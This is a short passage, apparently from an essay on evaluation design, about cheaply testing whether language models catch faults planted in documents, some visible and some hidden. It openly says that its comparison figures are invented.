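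These figures are invented, and the real ones will change as models improve, so results from a two-year-old model may be of little use. Researchers can repeat such a test cheaply whenever a new model appears, which they can't do with 340 professional reviewers. They should plant some faults that are visible in the documents and others that aren't. A model might easily notice that two stopping distances are inconsistent, but it is harder to notice that the doors are glass when every document calls them "doors".
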